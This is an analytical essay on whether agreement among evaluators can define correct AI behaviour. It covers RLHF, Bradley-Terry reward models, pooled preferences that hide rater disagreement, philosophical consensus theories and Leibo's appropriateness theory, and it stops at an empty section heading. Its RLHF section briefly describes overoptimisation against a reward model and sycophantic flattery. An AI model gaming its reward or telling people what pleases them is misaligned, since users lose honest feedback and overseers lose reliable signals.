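# Whether evaluator consensus can define correct AI behaviour, and how far it extends to new cases

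## How evaluators' judgements become a standard for AI behaviour

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives a common definition, which covers an AI's goals and values as well as its behaviour, and a working definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". Much current research uses the working definition because scientists still know little about what goals, if any, today's systems have. Under either definition, the behaviour has to meet some standard, which is called the alignment target.

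Developers take much of their standard for AI behaviour from evaluators, the people or sometimes other AI models who judge a system's outputs. Some accounts of alignment go further and define correct behaviour as whatever a community of evaluators agrees on, or would come to agree on. In practice, a model learns to imitate evaluators' preferences and then has to act in situations that none of them has seen. Whether the definition is correct is a separate question from whether the imitation succeeds.

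### Choosing a target

Suppose a user is about to leave her job to open a subscription bakery, and she asks a chatbot for blunt feedback on the plan she has written. The plan is poor, because its own figures put monthly costs above monthly revenue and it assumes that a third of her town will subscribe within a year.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, takes from the philosopher Iason Gabriel a list of things a developer could align a system with: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. Several of these differ for the user in this example. She instructs the system to be blunt, probably intends to learn whether to resign, might prefer to read praise, and has an interest in keeping her savings. Großmann also separates the normative problem of deciding what the target should be from the epistemic problem of finding out what people want.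 Asking evaluators seems to be a method for the epistemic problem, but accounts that define correctness by agreement also use it to settle the normative one, which requires a much stronger claim.

Research papers often leave their alignment target unstated. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, collected 281 language-technology papers on the social desirability of AI behaviour and had annotators label each paper's alignment target. The most frequent label was "underspecified", though the annotators worked from titles and abstracts, so some of those papers may name a target in the full text. Another group of 75 papers treats alignment as combining and optimising preferences. Dönmez and Falenska found that these papers use the available preference data as the norm itself, and that the values or morals behind the ratings enter only indirectly.

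A developer can instead write the standard down. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith set out how the company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave. They ask it to avoid sycophancy, meaning flattery and telling people what pleases them, and to be honest with people "even if it's not what they want to hear". By that standard, the chatbot should say that the numbers in the bakery plan do not add up, but the standard gives less guidance on how to word this. Askell says in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) that a model may say something hard to hear but should not be harsh or mean, and somebody still has to judge which wordings are harsh.

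### Tasks with an independent check

For some tasks, people's approval matters little. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers compiled the code, ran the exported proof through several separately written checking programs, and used two tools to confirm that the final theorem matched the hypothesis as stated in Lean's mathematical library. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled in his own run and that a second, independent checker found no errors in nearly 1.5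 million declarations.

Human judgement did enter at one point, the wording of the formal statement. A checker can confirm that a proof establishes the statement, but not that the statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the wording. Their agreement is a good reason to trust it, but would not have made it correct if it had been wrong.

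Advice and tone are harder to check against a right answer. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert says developers use preferences "when there is no right answer", such as when judging which poem is better, which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder. He contrasts these with a maths answer or a program that passes its tests.

Many ordinary responses combine claims that can be checked with qualities that are a matter of judgement. When a woman asks for feedback on her plan to leave her job and open a bakery, a spreadsheet can check whether the bakery's costs exceed its revenue. It is also a matter of fact whether a third of the town will subscribe, but nobody will know for a year, and by then she will have resigned. Only somebody's judgement can settle whether the feedback is blunt in the way she wanted. An evaluator who prefers one response to another gives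 a single verdict on all three.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known way to turn evaluators' judgements into AI behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail how OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that follows instructions.

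The process starts with prompts, the requests a user might type. OpenAI took most of them from customers of its commercial service. A team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers to some of the prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This produced the first version of the policy, the model that produces responses.

The contractors then acted as raters, meaning evaluators who produce labels for a dataset. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a rater ranked between four and nine responses. Any ranking can be split into preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label for the one the rater preferred. Four responses yield six pairs and nine yield 36. How the question is posed also affects the data. Lambert points out that some rating scales allow a tie, while an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work had no midpoint, so a rater who found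 two responses equally good still had to pick one.

The pairs train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Training adjusts the model until the response that raters preferred in each pair tends to get the higher number.

In the last stage, the policy is trained again. For InstructGPT, this stage used 31,000 prompts without human labels. The policy wrote a response to each prompt, the reward model scored it, and an optimisation algorithm adjusted the policy towards responses that scored higher. OpenAI added a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier version of the policy, to limit overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

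So the raters influence this last stage only through the reward model. If the bakery plan turned up among those 31,000 prompts, no rater would judge the response to it. The reward model would score the response, based on what raters had preferred in feedback on other things, perhaps essays and job applications. Ouyang and colleagues said these preferences came from "a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers, and did not represent broader human values.

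Among later methods, direct preference optimisation trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, and Constitutional AI uses written principles to generate the feedback. Großmann observes that in all these methods the model still has to generalise from a finite set of preferences, examples or principles to situations absent from its training.

### From choices to scores

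The link between a rater's choice and a number comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses. Then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r(A)-r(B)))}$$

Suppose response A to the bakery plan is frank and opens with the revenue shortfall, while response B is gentle, praises the idea and mentions the shortfall near the end. If A scores one point higher than B, the model predicts that a rater will choose A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. The probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 88% if A scores two points higher, and 95% if it scores three points higher.

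Training uses the formula in reverse to estimate the score gap from the labels. If 73 labels in 100 favour A, the gap that fits them best is the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is almost exactly 1. Even with only three responses, the method extends agreement to a new case by assumption. Suppose A beats B by one point and B beats a third response, C, by one point. The formula then puts A two points above C and predicts an 88% preference for A, though no rater has compared the two.

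The predicted preference between two responses depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding ten to every score changes none of the predictions, so no particular score means "good". A response can win every comparison and still be bad advice if the alternatives were worse.

Pooling the labels also hides whether raters share a preference or are split, which matters more for claims about consensus. A 73% preference for the frank response over the gentle one fits at least two quite different groups of raters. In one, every rater leans mildly towards the frank response and would choose it about 73 times in 100. In the other, 73% of raters would always choose the frank response and 27% would always choose the gentle one. Both groups produce the same pooled labels and the same score gap, so a policy that simply maximises the score will be frank with everyone in either case. That is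 a small imperfection for the first group, but in the second it gives more than a quarter of people the response they would always reject.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model never receives as input, such as the rater's identity. They imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly but does much more harm to the students who need it. The example is hypothetical, but developers ordinarily pool labels from different raters, and InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another on only about three in four comparisons. A developer can't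 tell from the score alone whether raters share a mild preference or are split, but could find out by recording who gave each label and asking the same people the same question again.

### Agreement as definition and as evidence

Suppose nearly all the raters prefer the gentle response because it reads well and none of them checked the figures. Is it the correct response?

According to the constitutive claim, evaluators' agreement is what makes behaviour correct, so the business advice is correct because the raters agreed that it was good. A single rater can be mistaken by departing from the rest, but the whole group cannot be. The evidential claim treats agreement as a fallible sign of a correctness that does not depend on it. On that view, the raters' agreement is only as reliable as their ability to tell good business advice from bad, and it is weak evidence in this case because they skipped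 the arithmetic.

A defender of the constitutive claim can reply that idealised consensus, rather than actual consensus, defines correct behaviour. Actual consensus is the agreement evaluators reach under existing conditions, with perhaps a few minutes per item. Idealised consensus is the agreement they would reach with specified improvements, such as more information, time or reflection. With an hour and a spreadsheet, the raters would presumably come to prefer the frank response. Askell and Carlsmith apply a similar standard to one person rather than a community when they count a user's reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person "would endorse on reflection" relying on it.

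Training labels record the judgements of actual raters, not idealised ones, so someone who holds that idealised consensus makes behaviour correct must still treat the labels as fallible evidence of what that consensus would be. In day-to-day work, this constitutive claim then looks much like the evidential claim, because both allow that a unanimous group of actual raters could be wrong.

Using RLHF does not commit anyone to either claim. Besides human preferences, Ouyang and colleagues measured how often models made up information when the response should have contained only what was in the input. They found rates of 21% for InstructGPT and 41% for GPT-3. This measurement would have little point if winning the comparison were enough to make a response correct. The constitutive claim is most plausible for matters like tone, where it is hard to say what else could make a response correct, and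 least plausible for factual questions such as whether costs exceed revenue.

### New prompts, new responses, new raters

A case can be new in more than one way. The simplest is a new prompt, like this bakery plan, which the raters never saw. Machine-learning researchers call a case in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution if its prompts, responses or raters differ. A new prompt may be either. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on new prompts from the same source, written by customers who had contributed nothing to the training set. They also noticed that the model sometimes accepted a false premise in a question, and suspected that the training data had too few prompts with false premises. A business plan that assumes a third of the town will become customers is one such prompt.

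The responses can also be new, because training the policy to score higher leads it to write things unlike anything the raters compared. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons involved responses from earlier versions of the policy. Suppose the blunt responses in those comparisons were usually also the ones that identified the real flaw. The labels would then fit a preference for finding flaws and a preference for curtness equally well. A later policy might produce a response that is rude about the bakery's name without mentioning its revenue, and the reward model could score it highly.

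New raters might judge the two responses differently from a contractor paid to label text, for example if they are bank loan officers or come from a place where blunt criticism from a stranger is an insult. Ouyang and colleagues made a first test of this with labellers who had produced none of the training data. If new raters disagree with the old ones, the reward model may have copied its own raters perfectly and still have missed the consensus that was supposed to matter, a problem that new prompts do not raise.

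Philosophical arguments and theorems can show whether agreement among evaluators could make behaviour correct, and whether any procedure could combine their verdicts and extend them to new cases. Agreement studies can show how far evaluators actually agree. Controlled experiments on reward models can show how much of that agreement survives on new cases. Observing deployed systems can show what reaches users, and trials of remedies can show what helps.

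## Philosophical arguments that agreement makes a judgement correct

The claim that agreement makes a judgement correct has a long history in philosophy, mostly in writing about art, science and justice. David Hume, Charles Sanders Peirce, John Rawls and David Lewis each tied correctness to agreement and specified who has to agree and in what conditions. They differ on whether such agreement makes the judgement correct or is only the best evidence that it is.

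### Verdicts of qualified judges

In *Of the Standard of Taste*, Hume argues that some people judge art better than others, and that the joint verdict of good critics "is the true standard of taste and beauty". A good critic has good sense, a delicate taste, practice in the art, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. Critics also have to judge in suitable conditions, with a calm mind, full attention and more than one reading, because even a good judge can be impaired, as a fever impairs a man's sense of flavour. Hume uses this standard to explain why nobody takes seriously a reader who ranks the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton, even though everyone's taste seems equally good if beauty exists only in the observer's mind.

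Hume explains delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a well-regarded wine from a cask. Both like it, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everybody laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume adds that the two men's palates would have been just as good if nobody had emptied the cask, though this would have been harder to prove.

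The key shows that the men could detect leather and iron that were in the wine before anyone tasted it, which seems to favour the evidential claim. It does not show that a hint of leather makes wine worse. For Hume, that depends on how people with healthy palates respond. He compares beauty to colour. Even if colour exists only in the mind, we treat the colour an object appears to have to a healthy eye in daylight as its true colour. On this reading, beauty consists in the responses people share in sound conditions, and good critics discover which qualities produce them. Scholars disagree about what Hume meant. Friday (1998), in *Hume's Sceptical Standard of Taste*, finds hints of several standards in the essay, including rules, critics' decisions, an ideal spectator and the test of time.

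Rawls (1951) applied a similar idea to moral disputes in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*. His competent judges need no more than normal intelligence, but they know the ordinary facts of the world and the particular facts of the case, reconsider their opinions when someone gives them reasons, and allow for their own biases. They can also imagine what each interest in a dispute means to the person who has it. Suppose two sisters claim their late mother's house, one because she gave up her job to nurse their mother there, and the other because she has nowhere else to live. A competent judge weighs each sister's claim as carefully as if it were the judge's own.

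Rawls counts only some of these judges' verdicts. The judge must have nothing to gain or fear from the decision, must have heard both sides, and must feel certain. She must not have reached her verdict by applying an ethical theory. The verdict must also be stable across judges and over time. If a third of competent judges favoured one sister, a third favoured the other and the rest could not decide, Rawls would set all their verdicts aside, because he sees no reason for confidence in a judgement on which competent people disagree.

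Rawls next looks for principles that would reproduce the remaining verdicts, case by case, if someone deliberately applied them. The principles should also win free acceptance in open discussion and settle new and disputed cases in a way that nearly all competent judges find acceptable. (He assumes that a principle has a definite application to a new case, which the work of Wittgenstein and Kripke on rules calls into question.) Finally, a good principle can override the judges' verdicts. Rawls observes that competent people often blame someone for a trait he could not have avoided having, but frequently withdraw the blame when somebody points out that it conflicts with the rule against blaming people for such things.

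Rawls treats agreement among judges as evidence, since a principle can show that judges who agreed were mistaken. But he leaves some room for the view that agreement makes a judgement correct, because he says little about what makes a principle correct beyond its passing the tests. He holds that objectivity in ethics requires only a reasonable method for validating moral rules. In *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, O'Neil defends him on this point against R. M. Hare and Peter Singer, who accused him of subjectivism. O'Neil argues that science too has only a rational procedure for justifying its principles, and that any moral argument has to appeal to a consensus at some point.

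### Ourselves under ideal conditions

Lewis (1999) argues in *Dispositional theories of value*, a reprint of a 1989 symposium paper, that something is a value if and only if we, rather than a class of experts, would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. For Lewis, valuing something means desiring to desire it. A smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes he didn't crave them desires smoking without valuing it. Conditions are ideal when we have the fullest imaginative acquaintance with the thing. Someone asking whether a solitary life is a value would have to imagine vividly what living alone is like, including the quiet mornings and the weeks of illness without help.

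This is a direct form of the constitutive claim, because it reduces facts about value to facts about human psychology. An opinion about value can still be mistaken, since people may be wrong about what they would value if they imagined it properly. Smith (1989), in a paper for the same symposium, points out that Lewis's definition covers only value in general, and that a theory of right action would have to build on such an analysis rather than compete with it.

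### Where inquiry would end

In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), Peirce connects agreement to truth in general. He proposes that we clarify an idea by asking what practical effects its object would have. Real things affect us by causing beliefs, so he asks what distinguishes true beliefs from false ones, and he finds the answer in scientific practice. One astronomer works out the speed of light from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons and another from the apparent shift in the positions of stars, while physicists measure it in other ways. Their results may differ at first, but they converge as each investigator improves his method. Peirce concludes that truth is the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". By "fated" he means only that the agreement is sure to happen.

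Peirce's judges are therefore all investigators, present and future. They must investigate for long enough, and follow the evidence instead of clinging to a favourite belief or deferring to an authority. He says that their final agreement is what we mean by truth, so in one sense agreement constitutes truth. But nobody can choose the final opinion, and Peirce adds in a manuscript that it depends entirely on the observations. Hookway, in *Truth and Reality*, reads the theory as trying to explain in practical terms what it means for reality to be independent of thought, which is nearly the opposite of saying that people make things true by agreeing.

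*The Practical Bearings of Truth as Correspondence* (Kaspers, 2023) sets out the American philosopher Richard Rorty's reasons for denying that inquiry is guaranteed to converge. Rorty argued that a person who doubts one of her beliefs can check whether it is justified but has no further way to check whether it is true, so aiming at truth and aiming at justification are in practice the same activity. He also held that people always justify their beliefs to a particular audience, and he saw no guarantee that different audiences will come to agree. Inquirers can still seek agreement with the people they talk to and try to include more people in it. Rorty did not define truth as this agreement, but he thought it was all that inquirers could aim at. Some writers on AI have since taken up that position.

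Huw Price, another pragmatist, replied that something would be lost without a separate norm of truth. As Kaspers recounts, Price imagined a community without one, the Mo'ans, who expect one another only to be sincere and to have evidence. Two Mo'an engineers might disagree about whether a bridge can carry a lorry. If both are sincere and have decent evidence, neither has any reason to think that either is mistaken, and they can leave the matter there, as other people do when their tastes in coffee differ. People who assume that at least one of them must be wrong have a reason to keep arguing, and Price thinks that this generally serves them well.

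Kaspers accepts Price's argument for science but rejects it for food. If one person loves a restaurant and another can't stand it, neither gains anything by agreeing, and an imposed consensus would leave many people eating dinners they dislike. Price's argument is strong against Rorty where people depend on the same facts, as everyone who crosses a bridge does, but it gives nobody a reason to seek consensus about a restaurant.

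### The Euthyphro question

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. The same question arises for human judges. If all the competent judges award the house to the sister who nursed her mother, they presumably have reasons, such as the career she gave up, and those reasons seem to support her claim whether or not the judges agree. If the judges have no reasons, it is hard to see why their agreement should matter.

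The best reply, suggested by Hume's view of taste, is that both explanations can be true because they explain different things. Good tasters notice a fault in the wine because there is a leather thong in the cask, and the leathery taste is a fault because people with healthy palates dislike it. If human palates were different, people might prize leathery wine, and few people would find that possibility disturbing.

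For scientific truth, Peirce can say that investigators agree because observations lead them to the same answer, and that an answer is true because investigation would lead to it. The first claim is more convincing than the second. Most people would say that different measurements of the speed of light agree because light really does travel at the measured speed, so the agreement results from the truth.

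The reply is hardest to accept in ethics. It raises the question of whether torturing prisoners would have been a value if human beings had been disposed to value it, even after picturing it vividly. Lewis says that his theory does not quite have this kind of implication, but that it comes "too close for comfort". A defender can avoid it by tying the definition to people's actual dispositions, so that torture would still be bad in the imagined world, judged by our dispositions. But the inhabitants of that world could tie their definition to their own dispositions in the same way, and the theory gives no reason to prefer ours. Most people think torture is wrong because of what happens to the prisoner, and they would expect it to stay wrong if everyone's attitudes changed.

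### When everyone is wrong

The people who laughed at the two tasters agreed with one another and were wrong. Hume also gives a less deliberate example. He thought ranking John Bunyan equal to the essayist Joseph Addison was as absurd as calling a molehill as high as the peak of Tenerife, and he expected his readers to agree. Few critics today would rank Addison far above Bunyan, who wrote *The Pilgrim's Progress*.

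When a consensus seems mistaken, Hume, Peirce, Rawls and Lewis can all answer that the wrong people agreed, or that they agreed in the wrong conditions. Hume trusts admiration that lasts for centuries and spreads to other countries, because fashion and envy fade. Peirce goes furthest, granting that everyone might accept an arbitrary proposition for as long as humans exist. The proposition would still be false, because another species with the ability and the will to investigate would eventually reach the true opinion.

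Rorty cannot appeal to a final opinion, so he can say only that a belief everyone now accepts may fail to convince some later audience. But a later audience can be better or worse informed, as when a library burns and people forget what was in it. Rorty hoped to do without the idea of getting something right, but he seems to need it to call a later audience better informed and not merely different.

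Peirce's version has its own difficulty with facts that have left no trace. If every copy of a Greek play has perished and nobody remembers a word of it, the play still had an opening line, but it seems that no investigation could recover it. Peirce considered lost books and replied that nobody can know in advance which questions will stay unanswered. He noted that a few years earlier, hardly anyone would have expected to learn what the stars are made of. This is a good reason to keep investigating, but it does not show that investigators would eventually answer every question. If even one question has an answer they would never reach, there is a truth on which they would never finally agree. Peirce himself called convergence a "great hope".

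### Choosing the judges

Defining good wine as whatever good tasters like is empty if good tasters are defined as the people who like good wine. Hume saw this problem and asked how anyone could tell real critics from pretenders. He answered that this is a question of fact, which people can investigate like any other. He is largely right about delicacy, since a wine merchant could put a trace of iron into one glass out of ten and see who detects it, without first deciding whether iron improves the wine.

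Freedom from prejudice is harder to test. Hume requires it of critics, but in the same essay he dismisses the Koran as a "wild and absurd performance", and a Muslim reader might consider him prejudiced. He also says that the best way to recognise delicate taste is to appeal to models and principles that many nations and ages have approved. That method works only if the approved works are good, which is part of what the critics were supposed to settle.

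Rawls does not define competent judges by their decisions or principles, because he wants to use their decisions to support principles. He instead picks traits that generally help people gain knowledge, and contrasts this approach with ideologies that reserve moral knowledge for one race or class. Intelligence and knowledge of the facts fit this description well. The requirement to weigh every person's interests as carefully as one's own fits it less well, because it is already a moral view. Someone who thinks a nobleman's claims deserve more attention than a servant's would reject it. Rawls's first principle of justice is that the same principles must apply to every competing claim, and judges selected for even-handedness would almost certainly accept it.

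This circularity does limited damage to the evidential claim, because one can use a rough idea of fairness to choose judges and later revise that idea in light of their decisions. It is a more serious problem for the constitutive claim. Suppose that impartiality is a correct value and that we used it to decide who counts as a judge. The judges' agreement then cannot be what makes impartiality correct, because we had to rely on that value before we had any judges. Something other than their agreement must make at least one value correct.

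### When ideal judges still differ

Hume admits that good critics will sometimes disagree. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, without being mistaken at any age. Hume accepts that no standard can settle a difference that comes from temperament, or from the customs of a country or period, when neither side is at fault.

Hume is less tolerant about morals. When an ancient poet describes vicious conduct without disapproval, Hume calls this a real deformity in the poem, and he says that a man who is confident of his moral standard will rightly refuse to bend it for any writer. But people with opposite moral standards can be equally confident, and both could follow this advice.

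The problem for Lewis is who "we" refers to. If it refers to all human beings, a single person with unusual dispositions could prevent something from being a value, and perhaps nothing would qualify. If it refers only to people whose dispositions match the speaker's, each group has its own values, and two groups arguing about whether a solitary life is good would not be contradicting each other. Roderick Firth's ideal observer theory (1952) defines ethical terms by the reactions of an ideal observer instead of the speaker's own group. According to *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022), this lets people with opposing moral views contradict each other. But it provides a single answer only if all ideal observers would react alike.

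The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that enlightened people who fully understood one another would converge in their values. Lillehammer replies in *Davidson on Value and Objectivity* that this argument supports convergence only on a limited range of fairly basic values. For example, ideal judges might all agree that suffering is bad and that sacrifice deserves some recognition, but still disagree about the sisters' house because some give more weight to sacrifice and others to need.

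Rawls does not think the variety of moral codes proves that competent judges share nothing. He thinks philosophers can settle the matter only by producing principles that pass his tests. O'Neil allows that conflicting sets of judgements might be equally valid for different societies, but thinks this unlikely.

A defender of the constitutive claim can also accept a narrower theory, in which a question has a single correct answer only where ideal judges would agree, and several acceptable answers elsewhere. This theory is consistent, and it is attractive for the choice between Ovid and Horace. It is much less useful for deciding who should have the house, since the sisters wanted a standard precisely because reasonable people disagreed about that.

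### Actual and idealised consensus

Anyone who defines correctness by agreement has to say whether the agreement is actual or idealised, and each choice has a serious drawback. Actual agreement has the advantage of being observable. Somebody could have counted the drinkers who thought the two tasters were fools, but the count would have given the wrong answer about the wine.

Counting how many people agree is not enough to establish a consensus. Hume noticed that some agreement is only verbal, because words like "virtue" and "elegance" already contain praise. Every writer recommends virtue, he remarks, but Homer's Ulysses lies freely and often for no benefit, while his son, in a later version by the French writer Fénelon, faces the gravest dangers rather than lie. Both writers agree that virtue is good, but they may disagree about whether a particular lie is wrong.

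Idealised consensus is more plausible as a standard because it excludes ignorance, haste and self-interest, but nobody has ever observed it. We can only approximate it by improving the conditions for real judges and seeing what they conclude. In the dispute over the house, a court could give the judges another month, the mother's letters and a long conversation with each sister.

With more reflection, some judges would probably change their minds, and somebody would then have to decide which changes were improvements. A judge who learns from the letters that the mother had promised the house to one daughter has learned something relevant. If another judge changes sides after hearing the homeless sister weep, the judge may have understood for the first time what the house means to the sister, or may have lost her impartiality. "More reflection" is not a neutral condition, because applying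 it requires a view about what good reflection looks like, and in a moral dispute that view is partly moral.

Leaving the values out of the description doesn't solve the problem, because a judge with complete information, unlimited time and no concern for other people could use what he knows to get the house for himself. Requiring him to care about both sisters equally assumes part of the answer that his agreement with other judges was meant to provide.

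The evidential claim faces a milder difficulty. Someone who treats agreement as a sign of correctness needs only some reason to think that these judges are reliable on this kind of question, not a complete description of ideal judges. She can sometimes check a judgement about wine by emptying the cask, but she has no such check for the house. There she has to rely on indirect signs of the kind Rawls lists, such as whether the judges knew the facts and whether any of them stood to gain.

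## Proposals to define correct AI behaviour by community agreement

Several researchers have proposed that community agreement should set the standard for AI behaviour. They differ on which community should decide, and on whether its agreement makes behaviour correct or only makes it legitimate for a developer to adopt a standard. Joel Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, make the most direct proposal, which is to replace the idea of alignment with appropriateness.

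### Norms as patterns of approval

Swearing is acceptable from a comedy-writing app but not from one that teaches kindergarten children. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) explain such differences by how people react. They call a behaviour normative when a "generically scoped conventional pattern of sanctioning" encourages it or discourages the alternative.

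A sanction is anything that conveys approval or disapproval, from a smile to a prison sentence. A convention is a pattern that people reproduce because of precedent, and it has generic scope if it holds across a large group of people who are mostly strangers to one another. Queueing is a norm in a country where strangers customarily glare at anyone who pushes in. One man glaring at people in hats does not make hats inappropriate, because nobody else has taken up his habit. Only the disapproval has to be conventional, so a norm against littering can exist in a town full of litter as long as people routinely tut at anyone who drops it.

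This is a constitutive claim about actual consensus. A community's existing habits of approval make a behaviour appropriate, and no further fact could show that the community was wrong. But Leibo and colleagues limit the claim to appropriateness. They deny that "appropriate" maps neatly onto "morally good", and they point to slavery, which people once considered appropriate. They also cite research showing that women volunteer for and agree to unrewarding tasks at work more often than men. Taking on such a task is appropriate, and even generous, but the overall pattern is unfair.

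### How norms reach a new situation

A list of approved behaviours would not help in situations it doesn't cover, so the theory has to explain how people apply norms. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) models a person as an actor with something like a language model in the brain. This component takes in the current situation and relevant memories and predicts what comes next.

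Suppose Alice sees an apple and a banana on a table. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, and her network completes the pattern with "Alice eats the apple", so she eats it. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she will probably eat the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would affect her more strongly and come back to her in many other situations. She doesn't need to remember not to eat a plate, because that knowledge is already built into the network. Norms can similarly be explicit or implicit. People can state explicit norms, such as laws, and recall them when needed. They follow implicit norms, such as how close to stand to someone, without being able to state them precisely.

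In Leibo and colleagues' account, people decide how to act in social life by asking what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what a person like them does in a situation like this. They don't have to maximise anything. On this account, weighing options by their expected value is another routine, which people learn to use where their culture considers it appropriate.

The account is supposed to explain five features of norms:

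- **Context-dependence.** A joke that is acceptable about one's own family may offend when it is about a friend's.
- **Arbitrariness.** People could greet each other in many ways other than shaking hands.
- **Automaticity.** People lower their voices indoors without thinking about it, even when distracted.
- **Dynamism.** Norms can change quickly. In one experiment that Leibo and colleagues cite, a minority with its own convention won over the whole group once it grew beyond about 25% of the members.
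- **Sanctioning.** Approval and disapproval maintain norms, partly by informing bystanders. Someone who tells a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully does not punish the prime minister, who never hears of it, but she teaches her friend what people expect of prime ministers.

The 25% result is a problem for defining correct behaviour by community agreement. If a committed quarter of a group can overturn a convention, the appropriate behaviour for an AI system could reverse without anyone learning anything new. Such a reversal would be harmless for greetings, but it could hurt people who rely on the system for medical advice.

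The theory also offers only limited help with new cases. Leibo and colleagues assume, only for customary situations, that adults who share a culture and language have similar networks, so most of them would complete a given pattern in the same way. They note that people may struggle when their surroundings are unfamiliar or norms conflict. When chatbots first appeared, nobody had a precedent for how a machine should answer a woman who asks whether to resign and open a bakery. One person might have expected it to talk like a friend and another like a bank manager. Where a community has not yet formed a habit of approving or disapproving, the definition strictly provides no norm, only a prediction of how people would react.

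### Communities that never converge

Different communities approve of different things, and the theory has no higher standard for choosing between them. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome...*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that AI safety does not need such a standard. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational agents would converge on a single correct set of beliefs and values if they had enough time, information and reasoning ability and were free from bias and coercion. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace to get a different but equally consistent geometry.

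Leibo and colleagues mainly criticise coherent extrapolated volition, an alignment target that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. It is a form of idealised consensus, namely what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together. They say that, on this view, a disagreement about values is a sign that somebody has made a mistake. They reply that many disagreements have persisted despite more education, information and time to think. They also fear that trying to build a single vision into AI would become coercive towards people who do not share it.

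Instead they ask how people who disagree can live together. They answer that courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold societies together even when people don't share values. A woman who loses a lawsuit may accept the ruling because she considers the procedure valid, or because the state will enforce it, and still think the judge was wrong. They take their guiding image from Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a quilt out of very different patches. In their view, an AI system should fit the community it works in, and institutions should handle conflicts between communities.

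Leibo and colleagues extend this view to facts. They argue that standards of evidence are norms that vary between cultures, so they would not assume convergence on any kind of question. This is the least convincing part of the paper. If one community judged business plans by spreadsheet and another by an elder's blessing, the same unprofitable bakery would run out of money just as fast in both. Leibo and colleagues also separate disagreements that better information might resolve from those that stem from incompatible values. This partly concedes the point, because it is close to the distinction between fact and opinion that they say they generally reject.

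### Does anyone need the axiom?

When Leibo posted a version of the paper on LessWrong, an online forum associated with the rationalist tradition the paper criticises, a commenter objected that nobody there needs the axiom. The commenter wrote that values are "free parameters in rational behavior", so people can have different values without being irrational. The commenter also argued that coherent extrapolated volition would act only where human values already cohere, and would not impose coherence on anyone.

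Leibo rejected the premise, arguing that people's values result from conventions, norms and institutions, so a model should explain them rather than take them as given. For example, someone who grows up hearing rock music at home and goes to rock concerts with friends comes to see herself as a rock fan, and then chooses rock.

Leibo's second reply was about how to find out where values cohere. He used the philosopher Michael Walzer's distinction between thin morality, which many cultures share, and thick morality, the detailed code of a particular culture. People punish violations of both in the same way, so the two are hard to tell apart from inside a culture. Researchers who look for coherent human values will therefore find what is coherent "as measured and understood by us, here and now", and people elsewhere will experience the result as an imposition. Leibo granted that this objection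 applies to practical versions of the idea and not to the abstract concept, but said the abstract concept does nothing on its own.

The commenter is right about Yudkowsky's definition, which covers only cases where people's wishes "cohere rather than interfere". It does not assume that people would agree on everything, although it would give an AI system very little guidance if they agreed on almost nothing. Leibo's reply about where values come from does not refute the objection, because a taste for rock can have social causes and still differ between people. His point about measurement is much stronger, but it also applies to his own proposal, because whoever decides which safety limits bind every community also belongs to a particular culture.

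Another commenter said that people who worry about AI causing human extinction want to align it with human goals, not to discover an objective morality. Leibo answered that these people may recognise the difference and still treat the two goals as identical without noticing.

### Fair principles and negotiated standards

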